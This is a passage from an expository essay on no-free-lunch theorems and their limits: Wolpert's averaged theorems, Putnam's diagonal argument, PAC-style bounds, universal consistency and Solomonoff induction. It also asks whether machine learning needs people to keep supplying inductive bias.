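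Wolpert weights all targets equally as a tool for comparing learners, and does not claim that they really are equally likely. Schurz's objection to that weighting has a precedent in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, which accepts Schaffer's law as true but finds it relevant only in "a uniformly random universe".

### Search

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search, the task of finding a good candidate among many. An engineer might search for a wing shape with low drag, and a delivery firm might search for a short route. A function $f$ defines the problem by giving each candidate a score. A search method evaluates one candidate at a time, using the scores so far to choose the next.

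Wolpert derives the theorem from a formula for how well a method does in a given world. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that the world poses problem $f$, and let $\Phi$ be any measure of success that depends only on the scores the method has found. The expected success of method $A$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid A] = \sum_f P(f)\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, A].$$

The factor $P(f)$ is the probability of each problem and depends only on the world, while the other factor, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, A]$, describes how well the method does on each problem. A method succeeds if it is good at the problems that are likely to occur in its world. According to the search theorem, the sum of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, A]$ over all problems is the same for every method, so if all problems are equally likely, all methods do equally well. In that case, a method that looks for the lowest point of a landscape by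 walking uphill does as well, on average, as one that walks downhill.

If every assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, the scores found so far carry no information about an untried candidate, so it makes no difference which one a method tries next. However, *Beyond No Free Lunch (2009)* shows that the theorem fails for methods that revisit candidates. A method that keeps returning to old candidates gets no new scores from the repeats, so a random search that avoids repeats will outperform it.

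Search algorithms can all perform equally and still perform adequately. If one candidate in a hundred is good enough and the good ones are scattered at random, any search that avoids repeats will find one after about a hundred tries on average.

A later result, which *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search (2020)* credits to Schumacher and colleagues in 2001, specifies exactly when the theorem holds. The set of problems must be closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives a problem that is also in the set. The set need not contain all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search methods have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation and each function in it is equally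 likely. They also extend the result to unequal weights.

Suppose a prize is in one of four boxes. If it can be in any of them, the set of possible problems is closed, because shuffling the contents always gives another problem in the set. A searcher then needs 2.5 openings on average to find the prize, whatever order they open the boxes in. If the prize can only be in box 1 or box 2, the set is not closed, because a shuffle could move the prize to box 3. A searcher who opens boxes 1 and 2 first then needs 1.5 openings on average, and one who opens them last needs 3.5.

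Few sets of problems meet the condition. If each of the four boxes can be full or empty, there are 16 possible problems and 65,535 ways to choose a non-empty set of them. Only 31 of those sets are closed, because a closed set must contain either all or none of the problems with a given number of full boxes. Igel and Toussaint report that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all sets in general, and that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. For example, neighbouring points on real land usually have similar heights. Shuffling the heights on a map would turn hills and valleys into spikes, so a set of realistic maps is unlikely to be closed.

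However, a set can have plenty of structure and still be closed. *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search* considers problems in which solutions become rarer as they get better. Shuffling moves the good solutions around without changing how many there are, so the set of these problems is closed and no method has an advantage on it. To gain an advantage, a searcher needs information about where good solutions lie in relation to one another.

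The theorem also assumes that trying a candidate reveals its score. In co-evolution, candidates develop in competition with one another, so a trial shows only how well a candidate does against particular opponents. Wolpert notes that some methods beat others on average in this setting. Programs that improve by playing against themselves are closer to this case than to the wing-shape example.

### A task for every learner to fail

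The standard existence theorem comes from a textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*. A learner receives $m$ labelled examples, where $m$ is less than half the number of possible inputs, and must sort inputs into two classes. However the learner works, there is a task for which some rule makes no mistakes at all, and yet

$$P\left(\text{the learner's error} > \frac{1}{8}\right) \ge \frac{1}{7}.$$

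Error here has its ordinary meaning and includes cases the learner has already seen. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a version of the proof that a computer has checked line by line.

Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof:

1. Let every input be equally likely to come up, and choose the correct label of each by tossing a fair coin.
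2. The learner's examples cover at most half of the inputs, so a fresh input is one it has not seen with probability at least 1/2.
3. The coin tosses are independent, so the learner's label for an unseen input is wrong with probability 1/2.
4. Its expected error, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least 1/4.
5. An average of at least 1/4 requires at least one labelling for which the expected error is at least 1/4. Choose such a labelling as the task.
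6. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner's error on this task exceeds 1/8. Its error is never more than 1, so its expected error is at most $q + (1-q)/8$. This can reach 1/4 only if $q$ is at least 1/7.

The coin tosses appear only in the proof, where they show that a bad labelling exists. After step 5, only that labelling matters. The theorem therefore does not assume that all labellings are equally likely.

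The condition on $m$ is easy to satisfy. There are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with more than 200 digits, and no training set will ever contain half of them. Hirata's version also allows infinitely many inputs, in which case the theorem holds for every sample size.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. First, another learner succeeds at the task, but the proof's learner succeeds because it always gives the labelling that is correct for that task, whatever data it receives. It learns nothing and would be useless on almost any other task. Second, the bad task depends on the sample size, so the theorem does not provide a single task that a learner keeps failing however much data it receives. A learner that fails a task with a thousand examples may master it with a million, and if the number of inputs is finite, a learner that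 only memorises labels will eventually make no mistakes.

### Putnam's sequence

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, had found such a task half a century earlier. In 1963 he attacked the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine. He required that it eventually detect any pattern a computer program can generate and that a computer be able to calculate it, and he proved that no formula meets both conditions.

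Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives the proof in a few lines. Take any computable learner that gives probabilities for the next toss of a coin, and build a sequence of tosses against it:

- Calculate the probability that the learner gives to heads, given the tosses so far.
- If it is more than one half, make the next toss tails. Otherwise make it heads.
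- Repeat without end.

The learner never assigns a probability above one half to the outcome that comes next. Yet a program can generate the sequence, because anyone who has the learner's program can calculate every toss.

The sequence can be simple. Laplace's rule first gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the first toss is heads. It then gives heads 2/3, so the second toss is tails. Its next probabilities for heads are 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7, and the tosses keep alternating forever. This pattern is easy to see, but Laplace's rule never learns it. The contrarian from the breakfast example, with heads in place of T, predicts every toss correctly. But the same construction applied to the contrarian produces an unbroken run of tails, which the contrarian always gets wrong and Laplace's rule learns easily.

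Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". For any machine, someone can build another that learns everything the first one learns and also learns a sequence the first one fails to learn. The new machine also fails to learn some sequence.

Putnam came fairly close to claiming that science needs people. He contrasted Carnap's formulas with a method he thought nearer to scientific practice, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that still fits the data. If the true hypothesis is computable and someone proposes it, scientists using this method will eventually settle on it. Carnap's programme seemed to imply that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)", and Putnam found this incredible.

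Sterkenburg replies that the two approaches are in the same position. If a program generates the hypotheses, the whole method is a computable rule and has a defeating sequence like any other. If the source of hypotheses is left open, the method is only a framework, and Carnap's approach can have the same freedom. Putnam's method would have an advantage only if its hypotheses came from a source that no program could match. The proof gives no reason to think that people are such a source.

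### Better, but never best

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) extends Putnam's argument to a family of related problems. In the simplest, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and guesses each before it appears. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on it is always right.

By this standard, every learner fails on far more sequences than it learns. If a learner is always right after some point, the sequence is a finite beginning followed by the learner's own predictions. A learner that always guesses 1, for example, succeeds only on sequences that eventually consist of nothing but 1s. Finite beginnings are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a learner can learn only countably many sequences. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, too large to number in this way.

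A more lenient standard allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. Every learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many others. Belot shows that the sequences on which a learner succeeds are still rare in a topological sense.

Belot also compares learners with one another, pairing each with an "evil twin" that makes the opposite guess every time. The twin learns none of the sequences the original learns, because from the point where the original is always right, the twin is always wrong. For a learner that makes definite guesses, Putnam's sequence is the one on which the evil twin never makes a mistake.

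Belot's other comparison, which he calls "better-but-no-best", matters more for autonomous learning. For any learner, we can build another that learns everything the first one does and more. Suppose the first learner cannot learn some sequence $s$. The improved learner starts by making the same guesses as the original. After each mistake, it switches from the original's guesses to the terms of $s$, or back again. If the original learns the true sequence, the improved learner will at some point be following the original after the original has stopped making mistakes, and from then on it will be right. If the true sequence is $s$, the improved learner makes no more mistakes once it has switched to $s$.

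Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that there is no best learner in Belot's setting, but some learners are strictly better than others. This conflicts with the slogan that all learners are equal.

If the original learner is a program, another program can improve it without human help by calculating the sequence that defeats it and adding that sequence by the switching method. The second program can then do the same to the result, and so on forever. Each step adds very little of practical use. A program that upgraded itself in this way could keep improving indefinitely, but its breadth would never be complete, because it would still be a single computable rule with its own defeating sequence.

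Putnam's construction still comes closer than the other results to limiting what a learner can eventually learn, because it gives, for any computable learner, a sequence that the learner never learns to predict, however long it runs. A person who knew the pattern could help the learner, but so could a second program.

| Result | What it assumes | What it concludes | Limit it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
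| Averaged theorem for learning | Every labelling counts equally; zero-one loss; only unseen cases count | All learners have the same expected error | Justification and breadth |
| Averaged theorem for search | Every problem in a set closed under permutation counts equally; no candidate is tried twice | All search methods do equally well on average | Justification and breadth |
| Existence theorem | The examples number fewer than half the possible inputs | For every learner there is a learnable task on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 | Breadth |
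| Putnam's construction | The learner is computable | Some computable sequence defeats the learner for ever | Breadth; reach on that one sequence |
| Evil twin | The learner guesses an endless sequence of 0s and 1s | Another learner succeeds only where the first fails | Breadth |
| Better-but-no-best | The same | Another learner succeeds everywhere the first does, and on more sequences | Breadth; counts against a general limit on reach |

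## Do the theorems rule out broad learning, or single out machines?

The averaged theorems weight every target function equally, and critics attacked this within a year of Schaffer's paper. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* points out that, under this weighting, 1,000 years of blue skies would be no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow.

R. Bharat Rao, Diana Gordon and William Spears made this a general objection in 1995, in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* They showed that Schaffer's law reduces to the trivial fact that, for each unseen case, any guess is wrong half the time if both labels are given equal weight. If all targets really were equally likely, all learners would perform equally well only because none of them could learn.

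Rao and colleagues proposed weighting each target by how likely it is to occur. In the breakfast example, suppose the oatmeal tends to stay the same, so that TTT and NNN each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six histories have 1/12 each. The repeater then makes an average of 7/6 mistakes in three days, and the contrarian makes 11/6. Some unequal weightings are symmetrical enough that all learners still have the same average, but Rao and colleagues saw no reason to expect our universe to have that symmetry.

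### Who has to justify the weighting?

Wolpert agrees that real problems do not come up equally often, but replies that unevenness alone does not favour any particular learner. If TNT and NTN were the histories with probability 1/4 instead, the contrarian would make 7/6 mistakes on average and the repeater 11/6. To defend the repeater, someone has to show that breakfasts tend to repeat, not just that some histories are likelier than others. In a passage from 1996 that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Wolpert concludes that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm".

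Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert's critics accepted the burden of justification too readily, and should have asked him to justify his own weighting. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities. Others proposed a "weak assumption of machine learning", which is that whatever presents us with problems is more likely to present some than others. Anyone who defends learning in this way has to justify the assumption, and so faces Hume's problem of induction again.

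Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that a probability distribution over all learning situations is meaningful. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, there is no reason to treat equal probabilities as the neutral choice, and philosophers and statisticians gave up that idea long ago. If they are physical chances, as Wolpert seems to intend, he needs to explain how learning problems arise with those chances. Wolpert once suggested that someone with enough knowledge of physics and human psychology could calculate the distribution, but this gives little reason to think the probabilities would be equal.

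Part of the quarrel comes from a change in what Wolpert claimed. In 1992 he wrote that nobody can rule out, by reasoning alone, a universe in which all learners do equally well. By 1996 he claimed that there *are* no distinctions between learners before one makes assumptions. The earlier claim follows from the mathematics, while the later one gives the equal weighting a special status.

The burden of proof seems to fall on whoever makes the claim. An engineer who says that mathematics alone guarantees her program's predictions has to defend the assumptions she left out, and Wolpert is right to press her on them. But anyone who uses the averaged theorem to predict that machines will fail has to show that the problems machines meet come from something close to an equal weighting of all possible problems. The evidence is against that. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free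 Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all datasets drawn at random are highly complex, while real ones tend to be simple.

### What survives without the weighting

This dispute does not affect the existence theorems, because they do not weight the targets. But they do depend on what counts as doing well. Sterkenburg's lecture slides, *Epistemology and theory of machine learning* (2023), describe an exception in which the task is only to estimate the long-run share of tasty breakfasts. That share is 2/7 if breakfast is tasty only at weekends. Reichenbach's rule, which reports the share so far, succeeds whenever the share converges, so no other rule succeeds where it fails. Sterkenburg calls this problem slightly trivial. No rule for predicting the next breakfast succeeds in every case where some other rule does.

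The theorems therefore do limit how broad a learner can be, but they don't show where that limit lies. A learner could do well on every task anyone will ever give it and still do badly on some contrived labelling of pictures.

### What a hypothesis class buys

Learning theory gives guarantees once the learner has a hypothesis class. Suppose the class contains $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, and the true rule is one of them. The learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. The examples come independently from the same source as the cases it will later predict.

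Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than 5% of cases. Each example has a chance of more than 5% of exposing a bad rule, so the rule survives $m$ examples with a probability below $0.95^m$, which is less than $e^{-0.05m}$. After 338 examples, that is less than one in 20 million. There are only about a million rules, so the probability that *any* bad rule survives is below 5%. In general, for a class $H$, an error limit $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to have

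$$m \ge \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. The inputs could be the $2^{784}$ black-and-white pictures from the existence theorem, and 338 examples would still do. Squaring the size of the class, to $2^{40}$ rules, raises the requirement only to 615. But if the class contains every possible labelling of those pictures, the formula asks for nearly fourteen times as many examples as there are pictures, and the guarantee is worthless. This is how the bound and the existence theorem fit together. The theorem applies to a learner that has to be ready for any labelling.

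If the true rule may lie outside the class, the learner can pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on its $n$ examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that its expected error is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |H|}{2n}}$$

above that of the best rule in the class. For a million rules, 2,773 examples bring the gap below five percentage points.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the same mathematics on a learner that picks the rule with the *most* mistakes, and show that it ends up close to the worst rule in the class. Yet under an equal weighting, this learner and the one that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes are both wrong half the time on unseen cases. They reconcile these results by working out what the equal weighting implies about the class. Suppose each case has 40 yes-or-no features, which makes about a trillion kinds of case, all equally common, and the learner sees 100,000 examples.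 Then for any class of a million rules, the best rule has an expected error of at least 49%, and the worst has one of at most 51%. The two learners do equally well because even the best and worst rules in the class are expected to perform close to chance.

This also answers much of Wolpert's point about choosing the method with the worst score on held-out data. With enough data, choosing by the worst score does nearly as badly as the worst available method, while choosing by the best score does nearly as well as the best one. Choosing by the worst score can then do better on average only where the methods are almost equally good.

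Some algorithms are also better than others for a given class of rules. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies numerical predictions scored by squared error. If a learner picks one of $M$ rules after seeing $n$ training examples, the gap between its expected error and that of the best rule shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln M/n}$ in the worst case. Averaging several rules in the right way can reduce this to $\ln M/n$.

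Wolpert warns against reading too much into such guarantees. The 95% confidence above describes what happens over many samples from one fixed target, whereas a user has one sample and does not know the target. The user needs prior probabilities for the possible targets to say how likely it is that this particular rule is bad. The limit on justification therefore remains, though the user knows that the method seldom fails if its assumptions hold.

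### Who supplies the class?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald infer that the no-free-lunch theorems misrepresent many standard algorithms. The theorems treat a learner as something that takes only data and returns a conclusion. But an algorithm such as "pick the rule in the class that fits best" also needs a model, their term for a hypothesis class or a prior. In the nineteen-number problem, the same algorithm predicts 0 if its model is the class of straight lines and 9 if its model is the rigged class.

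On this view, one can ask only whether the algorithm makes good use of whatever model it has, and the bounds above show that it does. It makes no sense to ask whether the algorithm itself suits the world, and whether the model suits the problem is a separate and local question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on Elliott Sober, who argued, much as Norton does, that every inductive inference needs some assumption but that different inferences can rest on different assumptions.

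Formally, a program can supply the second input, the model, even though people usually choose it and Sterkenburg and Grünwald speak of the "user" who supplies it. The program could train on half the data with each of 1,000 classes and keep the result that does best on the other half. By their bound, with 100,000 examples the outcome is on average less than one percentage point worse than if the program had been given the right class from the start.

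Something still has to provide the list of 1,000 classes. The program and its list together form a learner that takes only data, so the existence theorems apply to the combination. They also apply if an engineer picks the class by looking at the data, because she and the algorithm together take in data and return a conclusion. In some situations, the pair does badly.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that deep learning fits their scheme poorly. Large neural networks can represent almost any continuous function, so the class of networks is far too big to express a useful assumption. The usual training method tends to find simple solutions within that class, and the inductive bias comes from the method and the class together. Nobody writes this bias down as a model of the problem, and engineers may not know exactly what it is.

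### Learning almost anything, slowly

Nearest neighbours, one of the oldest learning methods, is another poor fit. To label a new case, it finds the $k$ most similar cases it has seen and takes a majority vote of their labels. If $k$ grows with the number of examples, but more slowly than that number, the method is universally consistent, meaning that for every fixed source of independent examples, its expected error approaches the lowest error any rule could achieve on that source. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) credits the discovery to a 1977 paper by Stone.

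This does not contradict the existence theorem, because the bad task in that theorem depends on the number of examples, while universal consistency concerns a fixed task as the number of examples grows.

Suppose each case is a point on a line divided into a million equal segments, each black or white at random. A sample of 1,000 examples covers at most one segment in a thousand, so the predictions of nearest neighbours are little better than guesses. With 100 million examples, there are about 100 in each segment, and nearest neighbours with a small $k$ makes mistakes only near the boundaries. A line with a trillion segments would need a million times as many examples, so although any such line can be learned from enough examples, no fixed number is enough for all of them.

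Luc Devroye proved that this is unavoidable. For any learner and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is some source on which the learner improves more slowly.

Restricting the hypothesis class can make learning fast again. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, show that when there are two possible labels, the speed of learning falls into one of only four categories. The category depends on a game in which a questioner repeatedly picks an input for which the class still allows either label, and may be given either one in reply. In a harder version, the questioner picks one input, then two at once, then three, and so on, and the class must allow every combination of labels for each batch.

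| Hypothesis class | Best speed at which the learner's extra error shrinks after $n$ examples |
|---|---|
| Finite, with at least two rules | Exponential, $e^{-n}$ |
| Infinite, but the questioner cannot go on for ever | Just short of exponential |
| The questioner can go on for ever with single inputs, but not with growing batches | Slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| The questioner can go on for ever with growing batches | Arbitrarily slow |

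Extra error is error above that of the best rule in the class. The speeds hold for each fixed source, and a difficult source can delay the improvement for a long time. Høgsgaard and colleagues find that for finite classes one method achieves the best speed both on each fixed source and in the worst case, while for infinite classes a learner must trade one off against the other.

These results count against one version of the limit on reach. If labelled examples keep coming from a fixed source, nearest neighbours approaches the best achievable error, and nobody has to tell it which class of rules to search. In practice, this doesn't help if the learner needs more examples than anyone could collect. So far, people have usually sped up learning in this setting by supplying a good inductive bias, which reduces the number of examples needed to a practical level.

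### Learning whenever learning is possible

All of this assumes a fixed source of independent examples, but real data often change. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, does not require such a source. He reasons that anyone who sets out to learn has already assumed that learning is possible, so a learner should rely only on that assumption. If a learner succeeds in every case where some learner could, then whenever it fails, no other learner would have succeeded either.

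His target function is fixed and free of noise, but the inputs may follow any process at all. Success means that with enough labelled examples, the average error on future inputs gets as close to zero as one likes, whatever the target. Consider a program that learns to name birds from photographs:

- It may have to fix its rule after a set of labelled photographs. Hanneke proves that no single learner of this kind succeeds under every process that allows success.
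- It may go on adjusting its rule as new photographs arrive *without* labels. Here Hanneke constructs a learner that succeeds under every process that allows success.
- It may also hear the right answer after each guess. This makes learning possible under more processes, but as Hanneke notes, whoever supplies the answers must then remain "present in perpetuity".

Hanneke left open whether one learner could cover every possible case in the last setting. In *Universal Online Learning*, Blanchard (2022) showed that a variant of nearest neighbours that uses a single neighbour can do this, although ordinary nearest neighbours cannot.

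The unlabelled setting matters most for the argument about people. Someone has to label the training photographs, but the learner then handles a changing stream of inputs without new labels or correction. In forecasting, even the continuing answers need not come from a person, since tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, gives no rate of learning, and does not cover a target that changes. Some processes also allow no learning of this kind. For example, if the only input is the date, no input ever repeats, and if the labels can follow any pattern, past labels carry no information about future ones. Hanneke argues that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a given process allows learning, so this has to remain an assumption, even when an engineer supervises the program.

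### People fall under the same theorems

The no-free-lunch proofs don't depend on what the learner is made of. A person who predicts three breakfasts is one of the 128 learners, just as a program is, even if she asks a program for advice on some mornings. If she tosses a coin to decide, she is a random mixture of the 128, and her average error is one half, the same as every other learner's.

Wolpert applies the theorems to scientists, treating a scientist with a fixed procedure for turning data into theories as a learning algorithm. The input is the set-up of an experiment, the output is its result, and the target function is the laws of physics. If every possible universe counts equally, and one physicist's theories predict new experiments better than a colleague's in some set of universes, the colleague's theories predict better in the rest. This holds even if all the experiments so far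 have had the same results in both sets.

If the averaged theorem showed that a machine cannot learn without a physicist, it would also show that the physicist cannot learn without somebody else. The existence theorem likewise applies to both. There is a labelling of pictures that the machine fails to learn, another that the physicist fails to learn, and a third that they fail to learn working together.

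Fauriat (2026) makes a related argument from outside learning theory in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*. He holds that every analysis considers a finite list of variables and possibilities, and that its stated uncertainty does not reflect anything missing from the list. In one of his examples, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, human engineers made the omission. Their models did not take enough account of how the rubber seals behaved at temperatures colder than the calibrated range.

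Fauriat concludes that the limit applies to any reasoner, human or automated, and that new considerations can enter only from outside the frame, "by another vantage, another witness, or through exploration". A second program could provide another vantage, and a program that runs experiments is exploring. Separately from the argument about frames, Fauriat thinks automation makes expert judgement more necessary, because programs currently produce predictions faster than anyone can evaluate them.

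### Could people be an exception?

The theorems cover rules that fully specify which conclusion follows from which data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that human reasoning may not follow such rules, since everyday and scientific reasoning perhaps contain something irreducibly informal. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam similarly found it implausible that any rule could lead from observations to predictions without going through theory.

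But predicting informally does not help by itself. Suppose a woman predicts whether her oatmeal will be tasty on a hunch that follows no rule and that she might not have again given the same data. Under the equal weighting, each new breakfast is as likely to be tasty as not, whatever the earlier ones were like, so her hunch is right half the time unless something connects it with the oatmeal. If she half noticed a smell of burning from the kitchen, she did better because she had information that the other learners lacked, and a program with a smoke sensor could have had it too.

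A person whose reasoning no program could reproduce might escape Putnam's construction, but nobody has shown that people reason this way. Even if they did, they would not be universal learners, because Belot's counting argument covers any fixed method of guessing, computable or not.

A more practical reply is that people know things the machine does not. This is often true, and a good reason to keep them involved. Fauriat describes a clinical model that predicts well for the patients in its training and test data. Then the hospital's catchment area changes, or doctors start to diagnose the disease differently, and the predictions get worse. The model's accuracy checks cannot reveal this in advance, because they use data from the old patients. A doctor who has heard about the new catchment area would know to be careful.

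The doctor has the advantage because she has heard the news, which the hospital could also send to the program. In another hospital the program might have the advantage, because it has seen more scans than any doctor could in a lifetime. The doctor's knowledge is extra data or a better prior, which she got from training and experience. Some of it may be hard to put into words and so slow to pass on, but the theorems do not imply that only a person can acquire it.

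Step 4 of the argument, that people must keep supplying the bias, therefore doesn't follow from the theorems. They show that a learner needs information or assumptions beyond its data, but they don't specify the source. The step could still be true of a particular task if only people can supply the missing information, which might be the case when the task is to find out what people want.

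## Could one general assumption serve almost everywhere?

If one bias worked on almost every problem, people would only have to supply it once. The best-known candidate is a preference for patterns that a short computer program could produce. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous a few years later.

### Description length

A short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, because it only has to repeat "01". A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to contain the whole list. A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

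There are few short programs, so few sequences can be generated by one. Goldblum and colleagues note that at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of all sequences of a given length can be generated by a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the sequence. With $k = 20$, that is fewer than one sequence in 500,000. Someone who weights all sequences equally, as the averaged no-free-lunch theorems do, therefore expects data with almost no pattern that a program could exploit.

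Solomonoff put the weights on programs instead:

1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program.
2. Write its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.
3. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that the computer's output begins with the sequence $x$.
4. After seeing $x$, predict that the next bit will be 1 with probability $M(x1)/M(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1.

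The learner discards any program whose output has contradicted the data, then predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. In the nineteen-number problem, $f_2$ is $f_1$ with an extra term that takes at least 19 characters to type. At eight bits per character, this makes the weight of $f_2$ smaller than that of $f_1$ by a factor of at least $2^{152}$, so the learner predicts that 0 goes to 0.

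### Where the guarantee comes from

The guarantee uses log loss, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits when a learner gave probability $p$ to what then happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and 0 bits for 100%. Multiplying the probabilities from successive predictions gives the probability $\nu(x)$ that predictor $\nu$ assigned to the whole sequence $x$, so its total loss is $L(\nu, x) = -\log_2 \nu(x)$.

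Now mix many predictors $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that add up to at most 1:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$. Therefore

$$L(\xi, x) - L(\nu_i, x) = \log_2 \frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

Solomonoff induction is such a mixture, and it contains every predictor that a computer can run. A predictor with an $\ell$-bit program has a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so the mixture's regret against it is at most about $\ell$ bits, plus a constant that depends on the choice of computer. Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound holds for every sequence, however it arose.

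Suppose a 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters of text, generates the data. Because the program predicts the data perfectly, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds about 1,000 bits plus the constant. Over a million predictions, that averages about 0.001 bit per prediction, compared with 1 bit for a learner that always assigns 50% to each outcome. Each time the mixture gives the wrong bit the higher probability, it loses at least 1 bit, so it makes at most about 1,000 such mistakes.

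This also follows from the weight of the true program, which starts at $2^{-1000}$. When the mixture loses 1 bit on a prediction, programs with half of the remaining weight have failed, so the true program's share doubles. Its share can't exceed 1, so it can double at most 1,000 times.

If the program includes some randomness, nobody can predict its output perfectly. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the mixture then loses, on average, at most about 1,000 bits more than the best possible predictor. The bound does not determine when the losses occur. If a program prints half a million 0s and then only 1s, the learner's largest loss comes when the 1s begin.

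Schurz's bound for meta-induction grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The bound for log loss doesn't grow, because log loss favours a learner that hedges while uncertain.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. If all million-bit sequences were equally likely, the best strategy would be to give every bit a 50% chance of being 1. Solomonoff induction would lose only a constant number of bits more than that strategy, because the strategy is itself a short program. Solomonoff induction therefore predicts almost as well as that strategy on patternless data, and much better on data generated by short programs.

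### A learner that can look things up

The bound is weak when the general learner is compared with a specialized program. A forecasting program that contains a century of weather records might be a billion bits long, so it could beat the general learner by a billion bits without violating the bound. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the learner consult an oracle that holds all the information already available to the learner, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. If the weather records are online, a program can fetch them with a short command instead of containing them.

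Whether a program counts as short then depends on what the learner already knows and can access, not on absolute simplicity. One of their examples is the text of *Hamlet*. A reader without a copy needs the whole play, one with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and one who has memorised it needs only the title.

Let $q$ be the oracle, $M^q$ the learner that can consult it, and $p$ the code of a rival predictor $\mu_p$. Define $MI^q(p:x)$ as the number of bits by which the learner's loss on the data $x$ would fall if it could also read the rival's code. The theorem is that, for some constant $c$,

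$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p:x) + c.$$

A learner that could read the rival's code could run it and do about as well as the rival or better. So the rival's lead over the actual learner can't be much larger than the improvement the learner would get from reading the code.

For example, a rival whose code contained the results of next year's 500 most evenly matched tennis games could beat the learner by about 500 bits. Another rival's code might contain a million random digits that have nothing to do with the data. The older bound would allow this second rival a huge lead because its code is long, while the new one would allow it almost none.

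Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create such information from nothing. They conclude that if all physical processes, including an engineer's thinking, are computable, no realistic method does much better than $M^q$.

The theorem limits the learner's regret relative to its realistic rivals, so all of them may do badly if nothing in the oracle is relevant to the data. People also still have a role, because an engineer can improve the learner's predictions by adding knowledge that the oracle lacks. Adding text does not always add information, though. A library of every possible 410-page book would contain next year's results, but directions to the right book would be as long as the book itself.

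### Nobody can run it

Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter argued for Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard" in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Solomonoff induction can only be an ideal, because adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. Putnam's construction leads to the same conclusion, since it defeats any learner that a computer can run.

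A computer can approximate the mixture by running all programs in parallel and halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, this competes with every fast, short predictor, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the predictor's length. For a 40-bit program, the slowdown is about a trillionfold. For the 1,000-bit program in the example above, the slowdown factor has 302 digits, so finding that program would take an impossible amount of computing, even though the learner would need only modest evidence.

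The approximate predictions converge, but they can get worse along the way, so nobody knows when they are good enough. Sterkenburg points out that a computable rule for when to stop would turn the procedure into a computable predictor, and every such predictor fails on some computable sequence.

He also doubts that Solomonoff induction offers any guidance as an ideal. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it under some choice of universal computer and time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice needed so much mathematics.

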